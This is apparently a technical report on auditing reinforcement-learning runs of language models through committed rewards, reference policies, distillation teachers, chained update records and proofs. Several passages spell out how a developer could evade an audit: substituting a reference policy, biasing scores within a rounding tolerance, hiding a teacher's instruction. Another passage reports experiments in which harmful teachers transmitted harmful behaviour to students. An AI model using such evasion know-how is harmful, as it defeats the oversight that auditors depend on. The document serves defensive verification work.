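
r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₁(y)) = [r(y) + β log(π₁(y) / π₀(y))] − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Changing the reference policy from π₀ to π₁ is the same as keeping π₀ and adding β log(π₁/π₀) to the reward. The equality holds for every rollout, so it doesn't depend on training reaching the optimum.

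The agent that corrects invoices can ask permission first or correct the invoice at once. The committed rule gives both a reward of 1, β is 0.1, and the original reference policy chooses each half the time. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum is also 50/50. The developer then substitutes a reference policy that asks first 10% of the time and acts at once 90% of the time. This in effect adds 0.1 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.06 to the reward for acting at once and 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.16 to the reward for asking. Acting at once now has an undeclared advantage of about 0.22, and the optimum moves to 10/90. Rescoring every rollout would not reveal the substitution, because every score would be correct.

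A dishonest developer can also use the formula for the optimum to build such a reference policy. To hide a bonus s(y), the developer secretly trains a copy of the starting model with s as its reward and the same β. If that training reaches its optimum, the resulting policy is proportional to π₀ exp(s/β), and using it as the reference policy in the declared run adds s plus a constant to the reward.

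A commitment to the reward alone establishes how the developer scored each rollout, but not which behaviour the training objective favoured. For any committed reward and any given behaviour, some reference policy makes that behaviour optimal, as long as β is above zero. A commitment to the reference policy alone is also insufficient, because the developer can still choose the reward. The auditor needs the reward, the reference policy and β.

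With all three, the auditor can measure what the reference policy contributed. The natural comparison is with the model the run started from. For each sampled rollout, the auditor computes β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the starting model's. If the two are the same model, the result is always zero. Otherwise it is a reward that the auditor can examine alongside the declared one, for instance to see whether it favours rollouts that act without asking.

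### Estimating the penalty from sampled tokens

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because it is an average over every text the policy could write. Trainers estimate it from the tokens in the rollouts. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two usual estimates. Writing q for the reference policy's probability of a token divided by the policy's, they are

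K1 = −log q and K3 = q − 1 − log q.

Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. K1 is 0.92 for the first token and −0.47 for the second, while K3 is 0.32 and 0.13 for the same tokens. Both estimates average 0.22, the true KL divergence. K3 is never negative and varies less, so many developers prefer it.

The two estimates have the same average but lead to different updates. The trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, where the trainer differentiates it. The table shows how strongly, on average, each combination of estimate and placement pushes down the first token's probability in the example; the correct value is 0.35. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems.

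| Estimate and where the trainer puts it | Push in the example | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.35 | Stable, with the best scores |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.05 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward instead improved the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. The other model gained 16% and 4%.

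An auditor who replays an update with the wrong combination will get the wrong weights, so the developer has to commit to the code that computes the penalty. The settings file alone could be misleading, because a developer who put K1 in the loss could truthfully declare a β of 1 and name a harmless reference policy, yet the penalty would do nothing on average.

When K1 is in the reward, a change in the reference policy can be exchanged exactly for a change in the reward. With K3 in the loss, the sizes differ, but the example works out the same way. If the reference policy splits 10/90 between two answers that earn the same reward, the penalty pushes the policy towards 10/90.

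### A frozen starting checkpoint

The simplest and most common reference policy is the model as it was when RL began. Shah and colleagues use this model as the reference in all their experiments. The developer has already committed to it as the first weight checkpoint in the transcript, so they only need to specify in the settings that this checkpoint is the reference policy. The chain of proofs required for the starting weights already covers its earlier training.

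The auditor can recompute the reference policy's probabilities by running the checkpoint on the committed rollouts. Small errors matter, though, because when the penalty is in the reward, the trainer adds up the log-probabilities over the whole rollout. If each recorded log-probability were 0.01 too high over 1,000 tokens, the total would be off by 10, and at β of 0.1 the rollout would gain a reward of 1, as much as for a correct answer. Ordinary rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so if they are independent they would change the reward by only about 0.03 in this example. A tolerance for single tokens is therefore not enough, and the auditor should also check each rollout's total.

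### A reference policy that changes during the run

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that such resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

Each reset removes the penalty on what the policy has already learned. Suppose one of two answers earns 0.1 more reward than the other, β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either. The optimal policy gives the better answer with probability 73%. If the developer then resets the reference policy to this one and trains to the new optimum, the probability rises to 88%, the same as if β had been 0.05 from the start. After four such resets it reaches 99.3%. A developer who declares a β of 0.1 but not the resets understates how far the reward could move the policy.

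The developer can't commit to the later reference policies before the run because they don't exist yet. It can commit to the rule for choosing them, such as a reset every 50 updates, and save a checkpoint at each reset. The auditor then confirms that each new reference policy has the same hash as its checkpoint. If the rule allowed any earlier checkpoint, the developer could choose the one whose behavior it preferred. A reference policy that was never a state of the run, such as an average of several checkpoints, needs its own commitment and the same comparison with the starting model as any other outside model.

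### A coefficient that changes during the run

Shah and colleagues use values of β from 0.005 to 1. The table applies these values to the two examples above: the pair of answers with a reward gap of 0.1, and the change from a 50/50 reference policy to a 10/90 one.

| β | Optimal probability of the better answer | Undeclared reward from the substituted reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Over 99.99% | 0.01 |
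| 0.05 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 52% | 2.20 |

A small β makes the reference policy nearly irrelevant, and a large one makes it matter more than most rewards.

A trainer might adjust β automatically, for example by doubling it when the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is above a target and halving it when the divergence is far below the target. The auditor can recompute β at every update if the developer commits to the rule, the target and the initial β, and saves β with every checkpoint.

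Engineers may also change β by hand when a run seems to be going badly. Nobody can recompute that decision, so the developer should commit to the new value before generating the rollouts it will apply to. A dishonest developer has little room to manipulate training by choosing one β per update, but would have much more if it could choose a different β for every prompt, because it could weaken the KL penalty on some subjects and strengthen it on others.

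In GRPO, the effective strength of the KL penalty can vary between groups even when β is constant, because GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty in the loss undivided. In a group where four of eight rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.05 would without the division. If only one succeeds, the effective value is 0.033. The auditor can calculate the effective value from the rollouts' scores.

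### No penalty

*grail-v0* has no reference policy. Templar Research removed the KL penalty because several recent studies had found that it does little to improve reasoning and can discourage exploration or lower performance. It used a small entropy bonus instead, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. This gave the most stable training in its runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

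The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty, because a policy's entropy at each token equals a constant minus its KL divergence from a reference policy that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Anyone can compute that reference policy, so the developer needs to commit only to the size of the bonus.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* also sets β to 0, while Shah and colleagues describe the KL penalty as ubiquitous in RL on language models. In their ordinary runs, smaller values of β gave better scores, which fits Templar Research's account. But when they trained on rollouts from policies 5 to 20 updates old, some runs were unstable without a penalty, and a β of 0.005 stabilized them. They trained small models on mathematics and number puzzles, so these results may not hold for larger models.

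Training can limit a policy's KL divergence from the starting model even without a penalty in the loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that developers do this when they stop training once the policy has drifted a certain distance from the starting model, and that PPO limits the size of each step. PPO's limit is relative to the behaviour policy, so it slows the policy down without tying it to any fixed model. Early stopping does involve a fixed model, but only to determine which update is the last. The auditor can see from the transcript where the run ended, so a separate commitment to the stopping rule would add little.

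### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the older form, the teacher generates text and the student learns to predict it, so an ordinary training proof would include that text as training data. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the rollouts and the teacher only gives the probability of each token. Training minimises KL(π ‖ π_T), where π is the student's policy and π_T is the teacher.

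In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student generates several answers to each prompt, and the teacher computes the log-probability it would have given each token. The trainer sets each token's advantage to the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, then runs an ordinary RL update. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30. The method uses no answer checker, reward model or critic. Thinking Machines Lab notes that in a trainer that already has a KL penalty, the change can take one line of code that swaps the reference policy for the teacher.

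In the penalised objective, the reward is zero, β is 1 and the reference policy is the teacher, so the optimum is the teacher. An auditor who asked for the scoring rule would learn that there was none, even though the run had a definite objective.

The advantages are also hard to interpret without the teacher. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student with 4 billion weights answers a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan by doing the arithmetic and ignoring the melting. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. It does not give a low probability to the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it, so an auditor would find no penalty there.

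#### Why developers use it

On-policy distillation takes little compute and is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it after pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab cites Qwen3's technical report, in which a student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after the older kind of distillation. RL raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a student went from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates.

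On-policy distillation can transfer a teacher's habits as well as its skill. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a run in which a student trained without a task reward learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning and kept its performance.

#### The teacher as a reward

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy distillation is equivalent to RL with a reward of log(π_T/π₀) and a β of 1. The reference policy π₀ can be any model, because it cancels out between the reward and the KL penalty. A developer who declares this reward could therefore perform the same updates as one who declares no reward.

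They then multiply this reward by a factor λ. The reference policy no longer cancels unless λ is 1, and the optimum becomes proportional to

π_T(y)^λ × π₀(y)^(1−λ).

Suppose the starting model is the reference policy and gives two answers equal probability, while the teacher gives them 30% and 70%. With λ = 1, the student's target matches the teacher's 30/70 split. With λ = 2, the target is 16/84, which is further from the starting model than the teacher is. An auditor who tested the teacher would therefore underestimate how strongly the training target favors the second answer.

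Yang and colleagues find that λ above 1 consistently improves results on mathematics and programming. A student trained from several teachers, each specialised in a different field, outperformed every teacher in that teacher's field. When a larger teacher trained a smaller student, they got the best results by using the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference policy. Proving that run would require commitments to the student's starting weights, the teacher, the teacher's pre-RL version and λ.

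#### What the teacher's probabilities depend on

As with a grader model, a hash of the teacher's weights is not enough, because its probabilities also depend on the text it reads. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), one variant shows the teacher the correct solution along with the student's answer. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student with extra information. A developer could instead instruct a copy of the starting model to act without asking permission, then use it as the teacher for a student that never sees the instruction. The auditor would already have the teacher's weights, but the objective would come entirely from one sentence in its prompt.

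Trainers can also adjust the teacher's probabilities. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a temperature on the teacher's scores that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. With several teachers, a routing rule can pick one for each prompt, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. The trainer can instead combine the teachers, and *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the optimum is then a weighted geometric mean of their distributions.

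The trainer must also choose which tokens to compare. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes comparing the whole vocabulary, the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability, or only the token that the student generated. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16 tokens at each position and drops the rest.

| What to commit to | How it can change the student's target |
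|---|---|
| Teacher's weights | A different teacher has different habits |
| Everything the teacher reads | A hidden instruction changes its preferences |
| Temperature | Raising it from 1 to 2 turns the teacher's 80/20 into 67/33 |
| Tokens compared | With 16 tokens, the teacher's preference for a seventeenth has no effect |
| Routing rule | Programming prompts go to a different teacher |
| Weights of several teachers | Teachers at 90/10 and 50/50 give 75/25 with equal weights, and 85/15 if the first has a weight of 0.8 |
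| λ and the reference policy | With λ of 2, the target moves from 30/70 to 16/84 |

An honest description of a model can still be too imprecise to identify it. Thinking Machines Lab's account of its mathematics experiment names a teacher with 32 billion weights, but according to a side note, the run used an 8-billion-weight model because it performed slightly better. A hash of the teacher's weights would have identified the model exactly.

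#### Harmful teachers and harmless text

The student wrote all the text and the auditor can read it, so the transcript might reveal a bad teacher anyway. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They made teachers harmful by training them on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then trained students on harmless prompts, starting from the original well-behaved model. Another language model judged how often each model gave coherent but harmful answers.

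For a model with 8 billion weights, the rate was 6.7% before training and averaged 83.3% for the teachers. The students' rates depended on the training method and the prompts:

| Training method | Harmless general prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns to predict the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student matches all the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
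| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

In on-policy distillation, the student never saw any text written by the teacher, yet it came to respond harmfully two thirds of the time. Even training on mathematics problems raised the rate of harmful responses to nearly four times its original level. In a test on another model, Askin and colleagues removed every rollout that a language model judged harmful before each update, which discarded 15% to 20% of rollouts. After three passes through the prompts, the student was as harmful as one trained without the filter.

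The teachers and students in these tests descended from the same model, and the effect may be weaker when they don't. Within that limit, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on the rollouts. Committing to the prompts and the student's text would not have exposed the problem, and replaying the updates would have shown only that they were computed correctly. The auditor has to test the teacher on subjects outside the run, because a teacher that scored only mathematics changed how the student answered other questions. A well-behaved teacher also returned harmful students almost to the original model's level.

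#### Recomputing the teacher's scores

An auditor who has the teacher can easily check its scores. The teacher scores each sampled rollout in a single forward pass and generates no text, so there is no random sampling to reproduce. The auditor compares the score of each token and the total for each rollout, as with a frozen checkpoint.

A teacher that another company hosts causes the same difficulty as a hosted grader model. In June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab added a note that its training service no longer offered the teacher and student from its experiments. An auditor could still download both models because their weights are public, but could not download the weights of a proprietary teacher.

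Some runs combine a teacher with an ordinary reward, which LMSYS's software supports, but the two can conflict. *When to Follow the Teacher* shows that plain distillation can raise or lower the task reward, depending on whether the teacher's choices are better than the student's own. The auditor should work out how much the teacher and the reward each contributed to the advantages, because a run's declared reward for correct invoices could be accurate even if most of its updates came from the teacher.

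#### The teacher's own training

A proof could stop at the teacher's weights, for the same reason that it could stop at a reward model's.

The case for going further is stronger for teachers than for reward models, because a teacher is a complete language model that a developer can train privately with RL and then use to train others. Suppose a rule limits how much RL on programming a model may receive. The developer could train a teacher far past the limit, then distil it into a student. The student's transcript would contain no programming reward and, on the Qwen3 figures, perhaps a tenth of the computing that RL would take. Testing the teacher would show that it programs well, but not how it was trained.

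Under a rule that limits RL, the developer should have to prove the teacher's training as well as the student's, and also the training of any earlier teacher that the teacher learned from. If the auditor only wants to know which behaviours the run encouraged, a commitment to the teacher and all its inputs is enough, provided the auditor can run the teacher. The training record of a downloaded teacher may be as hard to get as that of a downloaded reward model, so an auditor enforcing a limit on RL would have to decide whether to allow such a teacher at all.

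## Assembling the commitments for one run

A hash of the reward model commits the developer to a specific model, but it does not show that any particular update used that model. To link the hash to an update, the developer has to write a record for each update that identifies the committed object behind every input, and chain the records together so that nobody can reorder or replace them later.

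### The record for one update

Suppose the developer trains the invoice agent for 10,000 updates, using GRPO with a KL penalty. A checker gives 1 for a correct invoice, and a reward model rates the tone of the agent's messages. At each update the policy writes eight rollouts for each of 132 prompts, and the trainer discards any group whose eight scores are all the same. The record for update 1,200 might look like this:

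| Field | Content | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | Hash of record 1,199 | The chain back to the start of the run |
| Policy before the update | Hash of the weights and optimiser state | The result of update 1,199 |
| Behaviour policy | "After update 1,195" | The weights hash in record 1,195 |
| Code and settings | Version 3 | Training code, learning rates, group size, limit on ρ, selection rule |
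| Prompts | 132 positions | The committed prompt list and the run's seed |
| Rollouts | Merkle root over 1,056 rollouts | Tokens, the source of each token, log-probabilities, replies from outside |
| Scores | Merkle root over 1,056 entries | Scoring rule, version 2: checker, reward model and the formula that combines them |
| Discarded rollouts | Four groups, with the reason | The selection rule |
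| Reference policy and β | Starting checkpoint, 0.1 | The first weights in the transcript |
| Policy after the update | Hash of the weights and optimiser state | The starting point of update 1,201 |
| Time | Signature from an outside timestamping service | The service's public key |

The record doesn't need a field for the advantages because the auditor can compute them from the scores. If the run had a critic, the record would also need the critic's weights before and after the update and the version that made each prediction. For on-policy distillation, it would need the teacher and all of the teacher's inputs.

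To check one rollout, the auditor asks for its leaf in the Merkle tree, which comes with eleven hashes (352 bytes), and then:

1. derives the prompt from the run's seed and confirms that it belongs in this position,
2. runs the behaviour policy over the text and compares the log-probabilities with the recorded ones,
3. reruns the checker, which gives 1, and the reward model, which gives 0.4, and applies the committed formula, here the first score plus half the second, to get 1.2,
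4. computes the average of the group's eight recorded scores, 0.8, and their standard deviation, 0.4, which makes the advantage (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 1,
5. runs the reference policy over the text to get the KL penalty,
6. repeats the update on all 1,024 remaining rollouts and compares the new weights with the record.

The hash of the new weights is useful in the last step only if the replay matches bit for bit, because a single rounding error produces an unrelated hash. An auditor who allows a tolerance needs the weights themselves and has to replay from one saved checkpoint to the next.

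Rollouts take little space. At 1,000 tokens each, with four bytes for a token, four for its log-probability and one for its source, the whole run's rollouts come to about 95 gigabytes, roughly the size of six copies of an 8-billion-weight policy at two bytes per weight. Checkpoints of larger models take more. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of a 405-billion-weight model at about 810 gigabytes. It suggests keeping the last hundred steps' weights, about 81 terabytes, and regenerating older ones by exact replay from occasional checkpoints.

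### Tying a rollout to the behaviour policy

The recorded log-probabilities connect a rollout to the model that wrote it, because text that was edited or came from another model usually contains more tokens to which the behaviour policy assigns low probability. The check is statistical, and Templar Research found that it occasionally flags honest rollouts in *grail-v0*, so *grail-v0* bans a miner only when a large share of that miner's sampled rollouts fail.

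*grail-v0* also requires miners to submit a four-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activations at each token. The validator recomputes 16 of these fingerprints per rollout, and a guess has at most a 0.16% chance of passing each one. But a miner can write the text with a model that needs less compute, then run the right model over it to get valid fingerprints. The fingerprints therefore show only that somebody ran the right model on the text, and the evidence of which model chose the tokens comes from the log-probabilities. Neither check catches a developer who samples many rollouts and keeps its favourites, so the developer still has to derive each rollout's random numbers from the committed seed.

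### What the developer fixes, and when

Before pretraining starts, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the developer publish one hash that covers a private description of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. An RL run has no dataset to hash yet, but the developer can hash everything that produces one:

h = H(H(code and settings) ∘ H(scoring rule) ∘ H(prompts) ∘ H(starting weights) ∘ H(reference policy) ∘ r)

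Here r is a long random number that prevents guessing. The rest of the schedule follows from the need to commit to each rule before the rollouts that it governs exist:

| When | What the developer commits to | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The hash h, which includes the rules for choosing β, resetting the reference policy and discarding rollouts; label records for any reward model trained in advance | A public beacon publishes a random number, which sets the run's seed |
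| At each update | The rollouts, then the scores, then the new weights | The record's hash goes to an outside party, and the next update begins |
| At each change of version | The new reward model, checker, β or code, with the first update it applies to | A new beacon number sets the seed for later rollouts |
| After the last update | The hash of the final record | The auditor confirms the hash, and only then does a random draw choose what to open |

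Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor sign the end of the chain before anyone opens the audit seed, so that the random draw comes last.

They also propose a test at the start. After the developer publishes its hash, the auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer must train on them for one step and prove that it followed the committed description. In RL, the auditor could pick random prompts, and the developer would produce the rollouts, the scores and one update. This would expose a container image that no longer builds or a reward model that doesn't match its hash before the developer has spent much on the run.

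If training deteriorates after update 1,100, engineers may stop at update 1,200, return to the checkpoint from update 1,100, fix something and continue. The next record should then point to record 1,100 for its starting weights and to record 1,200 as the record before it in time. The hundred abandoned records stay in the transcript. If the developer could delete them, it could train five branches and declare only the one whose behaviour it preferred, and every update in that branch would still replay correctly.

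### Methods of checking

An auditor can check most of a record by replay on a trusted cluster. The cluster needs every committed object and, for exact results, the same type of chip as the original run. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for this cluster and keeps the weights and text hidden from the auditor, but it requires the developer to do far more computing.

Hardware attestation relies on a private key that the manufacturer builds into a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the program's code and signs the hash, and the auditor compares that hash with the hash of the agreed version. The signature shows which program ran, but not that its inputs were genuine. In RL, if the sampling software is attested and logs every rollout it generates, a developer can't use that software to generate twenty rollouts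 and report only eight.

Akgül and colleagues combine attestation with zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning. Attestation from a protected environment shows that nobody has altered the software that picks the training batches, and the proof shows that the arithmetic was done correctly.

With attestation, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for agreements between rival governments, because a handful of companies make the chips. They estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. They propose instead a passive device that the auditor attaches to the cables between servers to hash the traffic. In many RL systems the sampling and training software run on separate machines, so such a device could also record the rollouts sent to the trainer. It can't capture traffic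 between the chips inside one server.

Attested values need a signature or a witness, and for human labels the auditor adds the relabelling audit.

| Object | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation | Signature or witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy update | Yes | Demonstrated for supervised steps only | Possible | Not needed |
| Rollout tokens | Yes, from the seed and checkpoint | Proposed | Possible | Not needed |
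| Discarded rollouts | Yes, if the developer logged them | Not by itself | Yes, if attested software does the sampling | Not needed |
| Checker's score | Yes | Proposed | Possible | Not needed |
| Reward model's score | Yes | Demonstrated up to 8 billion weights | Possible | Not needed |
| Hosted grader's score | Only with the host's help | Only with the host's help | Only with the host's help | The host's signature |
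| Critic's predictions; reference or teacher probabilities | Yes | Feasible for single passes | Possible | Not needed |
| Reply from a live website | No | No | Only that a relay received it | The site's signature or a relay's record |
| Human label | No | No | No | Signature, then relabelling |

An auditor can use more than one method. Liao and colleagues suggest accepting scores provisionally and demanding a proof only for a score that somebody disputes. This requires an honest challenger with access to the reward model. In a training audit, the trusted cluster could be the challenger.

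### How many scores to check

An auditor who rescored all ten million rollouts in the invoice run would repeat much of the developer's work. A random sample is usually enough. If a fraction *f* of the recorded scores are false, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the scores are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The probability is the same whether the run has ten thousand scores or ten million.

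The auditor can do these checks quickly on a trusted cluster. If the reward model has to stay hidden, the developer can prove the scores instead. Liao and colleagues' system, VRMaaS, takes 49.8 to 206.1 seconds per proof on one machine.

| Share of scores that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Time to prove them on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 24 minutes to 1.7 hours |
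| 1% | 299 | 4 to 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.7 to 7 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 17 to 71 days |

Proving all ten million scores would take one machine about 16 to 65 years, or a hundred machines two to eight months. Checking the finished proofs, at 1.94 to 5.11 seconds each, would take one auditing machine seven months to a year and a half, whereas checking 300 takes 10 to 26 minutes. These times may fall. Liao and colleagues report that for the largest model at 1,024 tokens, the slowest part, tying the computation to the committed weights, went from 3,802 seconds to 198 between two versions of their software, although the versions also differ in other ways.

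The auditor has to spread the sample over the whole run. Suppose the developer falsified every score in 100 of the 10,000 updates, so 1% of all scores are false. If the auditor checks 300 scores chosen at random from the whole run, the chance of finding a false one is 95%. If the auditor instead picks three updates at random and checks 100 scores in each, the chance is only 3%.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a small, concentrated change. A developer who falsified 1,000 scores out of ten million would escape 300 random checks 97% of the time. The falsified scores would probably make little difference if they were scattered, but they might matter if they all concerned one rare decision, such as whether to switch off an activity log. The auditor should also sample within the subjects it is most worried about, without telling the developer in advance which ones they are.

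### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Proofs of scores cover only part of an RL run. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would also have to cover the rollouts and the updates, and research on proving updates has so far dealt with supervised training.

In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the developer takes under a second to prove each batch update of an 8-layer image classifier with 10 million weights. The method can merge the proofs for many layers and steps because the training steps repeat the same operations in the same pattern.

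*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that produces a new proof after each training step. The proof for step 100 establishes that step 100 was correct and that a valid proof existed for step 99, so it covers the whole run up to that point. The developer doesn't have to decide the number of steps in advance, which would suit RL, but Kaizen assumes a committed dataset.

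Kaizen takes a lot of computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which has a third party replay the training, finds replay about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen on one training step of a simplified image classifier with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that Kaizen's prover is still 43 times faster than general-purpose methods for chaining proofs and uses 224 times less memory.

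Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues, October 2025) is a system for language models. It uses LoRA, which freezes most of the weights and trains only small added matrices, so there is much less to prove. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove on texts of 2,048 tokens, so a run of 10,000 steps would need two to four days on one prover, before combining the proofs. Checking the final proof takes under 200 milliseconds. The fine-tuned models had 2% to 3% higher perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text.

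This system uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Akgül and colleagues sketch an extension to DPO, in which the proof would also cover the ratios between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. DPO uses no rollouts or scores, so even this extension would not cover RL.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their method for the largest pretraining runs, where proving every operation would be impractical. During training, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. If an auditor later questions a step, the developer reruns it on ordinary chips and proves that randomly chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the committed inputs. If 1% of all entries are wrong, checking 4,605 of them will miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, whereas earlier systems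 prove a whole-number approximation.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in its native arithmetic. The paper calls this proof the riskiest step in its plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign.

None of these systems covers an RL objective. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list RL as an open problem and say an extension would need committed random seeds, proof that the policy produced the rollouts, a committed reference policy, a committed reward and a check of PPO's clipping for each sampled token. If the reward comes from a trained model, they would also require a commitment to that model's training run. They recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a program computes the reward.

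Their list is a good start, but it omits the critic, discarded rollouts and human labels. It also treats a rollout as fully determined by the policy and the seed, which is true only if the agent gets no replies from outside.

The update may be the easiest of the missing parts to prove. A proof system for fine-tuning would mainly need to add the advantages, the probability ratio, the clipping and the KL penalty. The scores would take much longer, with the 1,024 behind a single update needing 14 to 59 hours at VRMaaS's speeds. Proofs for RL will probably have to rely on sampling even if the update becomes quick to prove.

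### Small differences in scores

A recomputed score may differ slightly from the recorded one, and in RL this can have a large effect. Suppose the two rollouts in a group score 3.00 and 3.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages are about −1 and +1. If the auditor's chip computes 2.99 for the second rollout, the advantages swap. Groups of eight are less sensitive, but close scores can still change order.

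The auditor should therefore replay the update with the recorded scores, and use recomputed scores only to check the recorded ones. Otherwise an honest developer could fail the replay because of a rounding difference of two hundredths of a point.

Liao and colleagues accept a whole-number version of a reward model only if, among other conditions, it prefers the same response as the original in at least 97% of pairs and its scores differ from the original's by no more than 0.5 on average. None of their settings with 512 tokens or more meets both of these conditions. For the largest model at 1,024 tokens, one score in twenty is off by more than 7.3. Since many rollouts are longer than that, the developer would need to use finer arithmetic or train on the whole-number scores themselves.

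A tolerance also lets a dishonest developer bias scores by small amounts. If the tolerance is 0.05, the developer can add 0.04 to the score of every rollout that acts without asking, and each score will pass. The auditor can detect this by averaging the differences between reported and recomputed scores over a hundred such rollouts, because honest rounding errors should not favour one behaviour. If rounding errors are typically about 0.01, the average should be within a few thousandths of zero, so 0.04 would stand out. This test can only find biases in the behaviours the auditor chooses to compare.

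Deterministic arithmetic avoids most of the problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reported an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% of training time for a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. Most of that comes from the backward pass, which scoring doesn't use, so deterministic scoring should have less overhead, though they didn't measure it.

Even exact arithmetic won't remove every mismatch, because chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. An isolated mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but several mismatches that raise the scores of the same behaviour are much stronger evidence.

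### Keeping reward models and rubrics private

Developers have good reasons to keep their scoring rules private, since a reward model can be expensive to build and anyone who reads a grader's rubric learns how to write answers that score well without being good. The random number in the commitment keeps it from revealing anything, so secrets are at risk only when the auditor checks something.

A trusted cluster or a zero-knowledge proof can confirm the scores without showing the auditor the scoring rule, although VRMaaS isn't completely private. It gives the auditor some numbers computed from the committed weights to confirm that the proof used those weights. Each number is a single weighted sum over a large block of weights, so a few hundred audits should reveal little. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that hiding these numbers would require a different kind of commitment.

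Hiding the scoring rule completely would defeat the purpose of many audits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the description of the training step private, so the auditor sees only its hash. This works for checking a rule about the amount of computing. If an RL run's scoring rule were hidden this way, the auditor would learn that the developer had followed some committed rule throughout, but not whether that rule rewarded correct invoices or acting without permission.

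As a workable compromise, the auditor could read the rubric, the checker's code and the formula that combines the scores inside the trusted cluster, without taking copies out. The reward model's weights could stay hidden, since reading them would tell the auditor little. The auditor would test the model by submitting its own responses and seeing the scores. The developer would want to cap these queries, because someone could train a copy of the reward model from enough of the scores. The developer shouldn't see the test responses before the run ends, or it could train the next version of the reward model to give them harmless scores.

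## What the committed objects reveal about the system being trained

If the records of a run form an unbroken chain, and every score and update that the auditor samples passes, the auditor knows how the developer trained the model but may still want to know what kind of system it is. It could be a narrow tool that does one job on request, or an autonomous agent that chooses its own actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. The records don't include this classification, so the auditor has to infer it, and which evidence is useful depends on the rule the auditor is enforcing.

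### Rules that mention reinforcement learning

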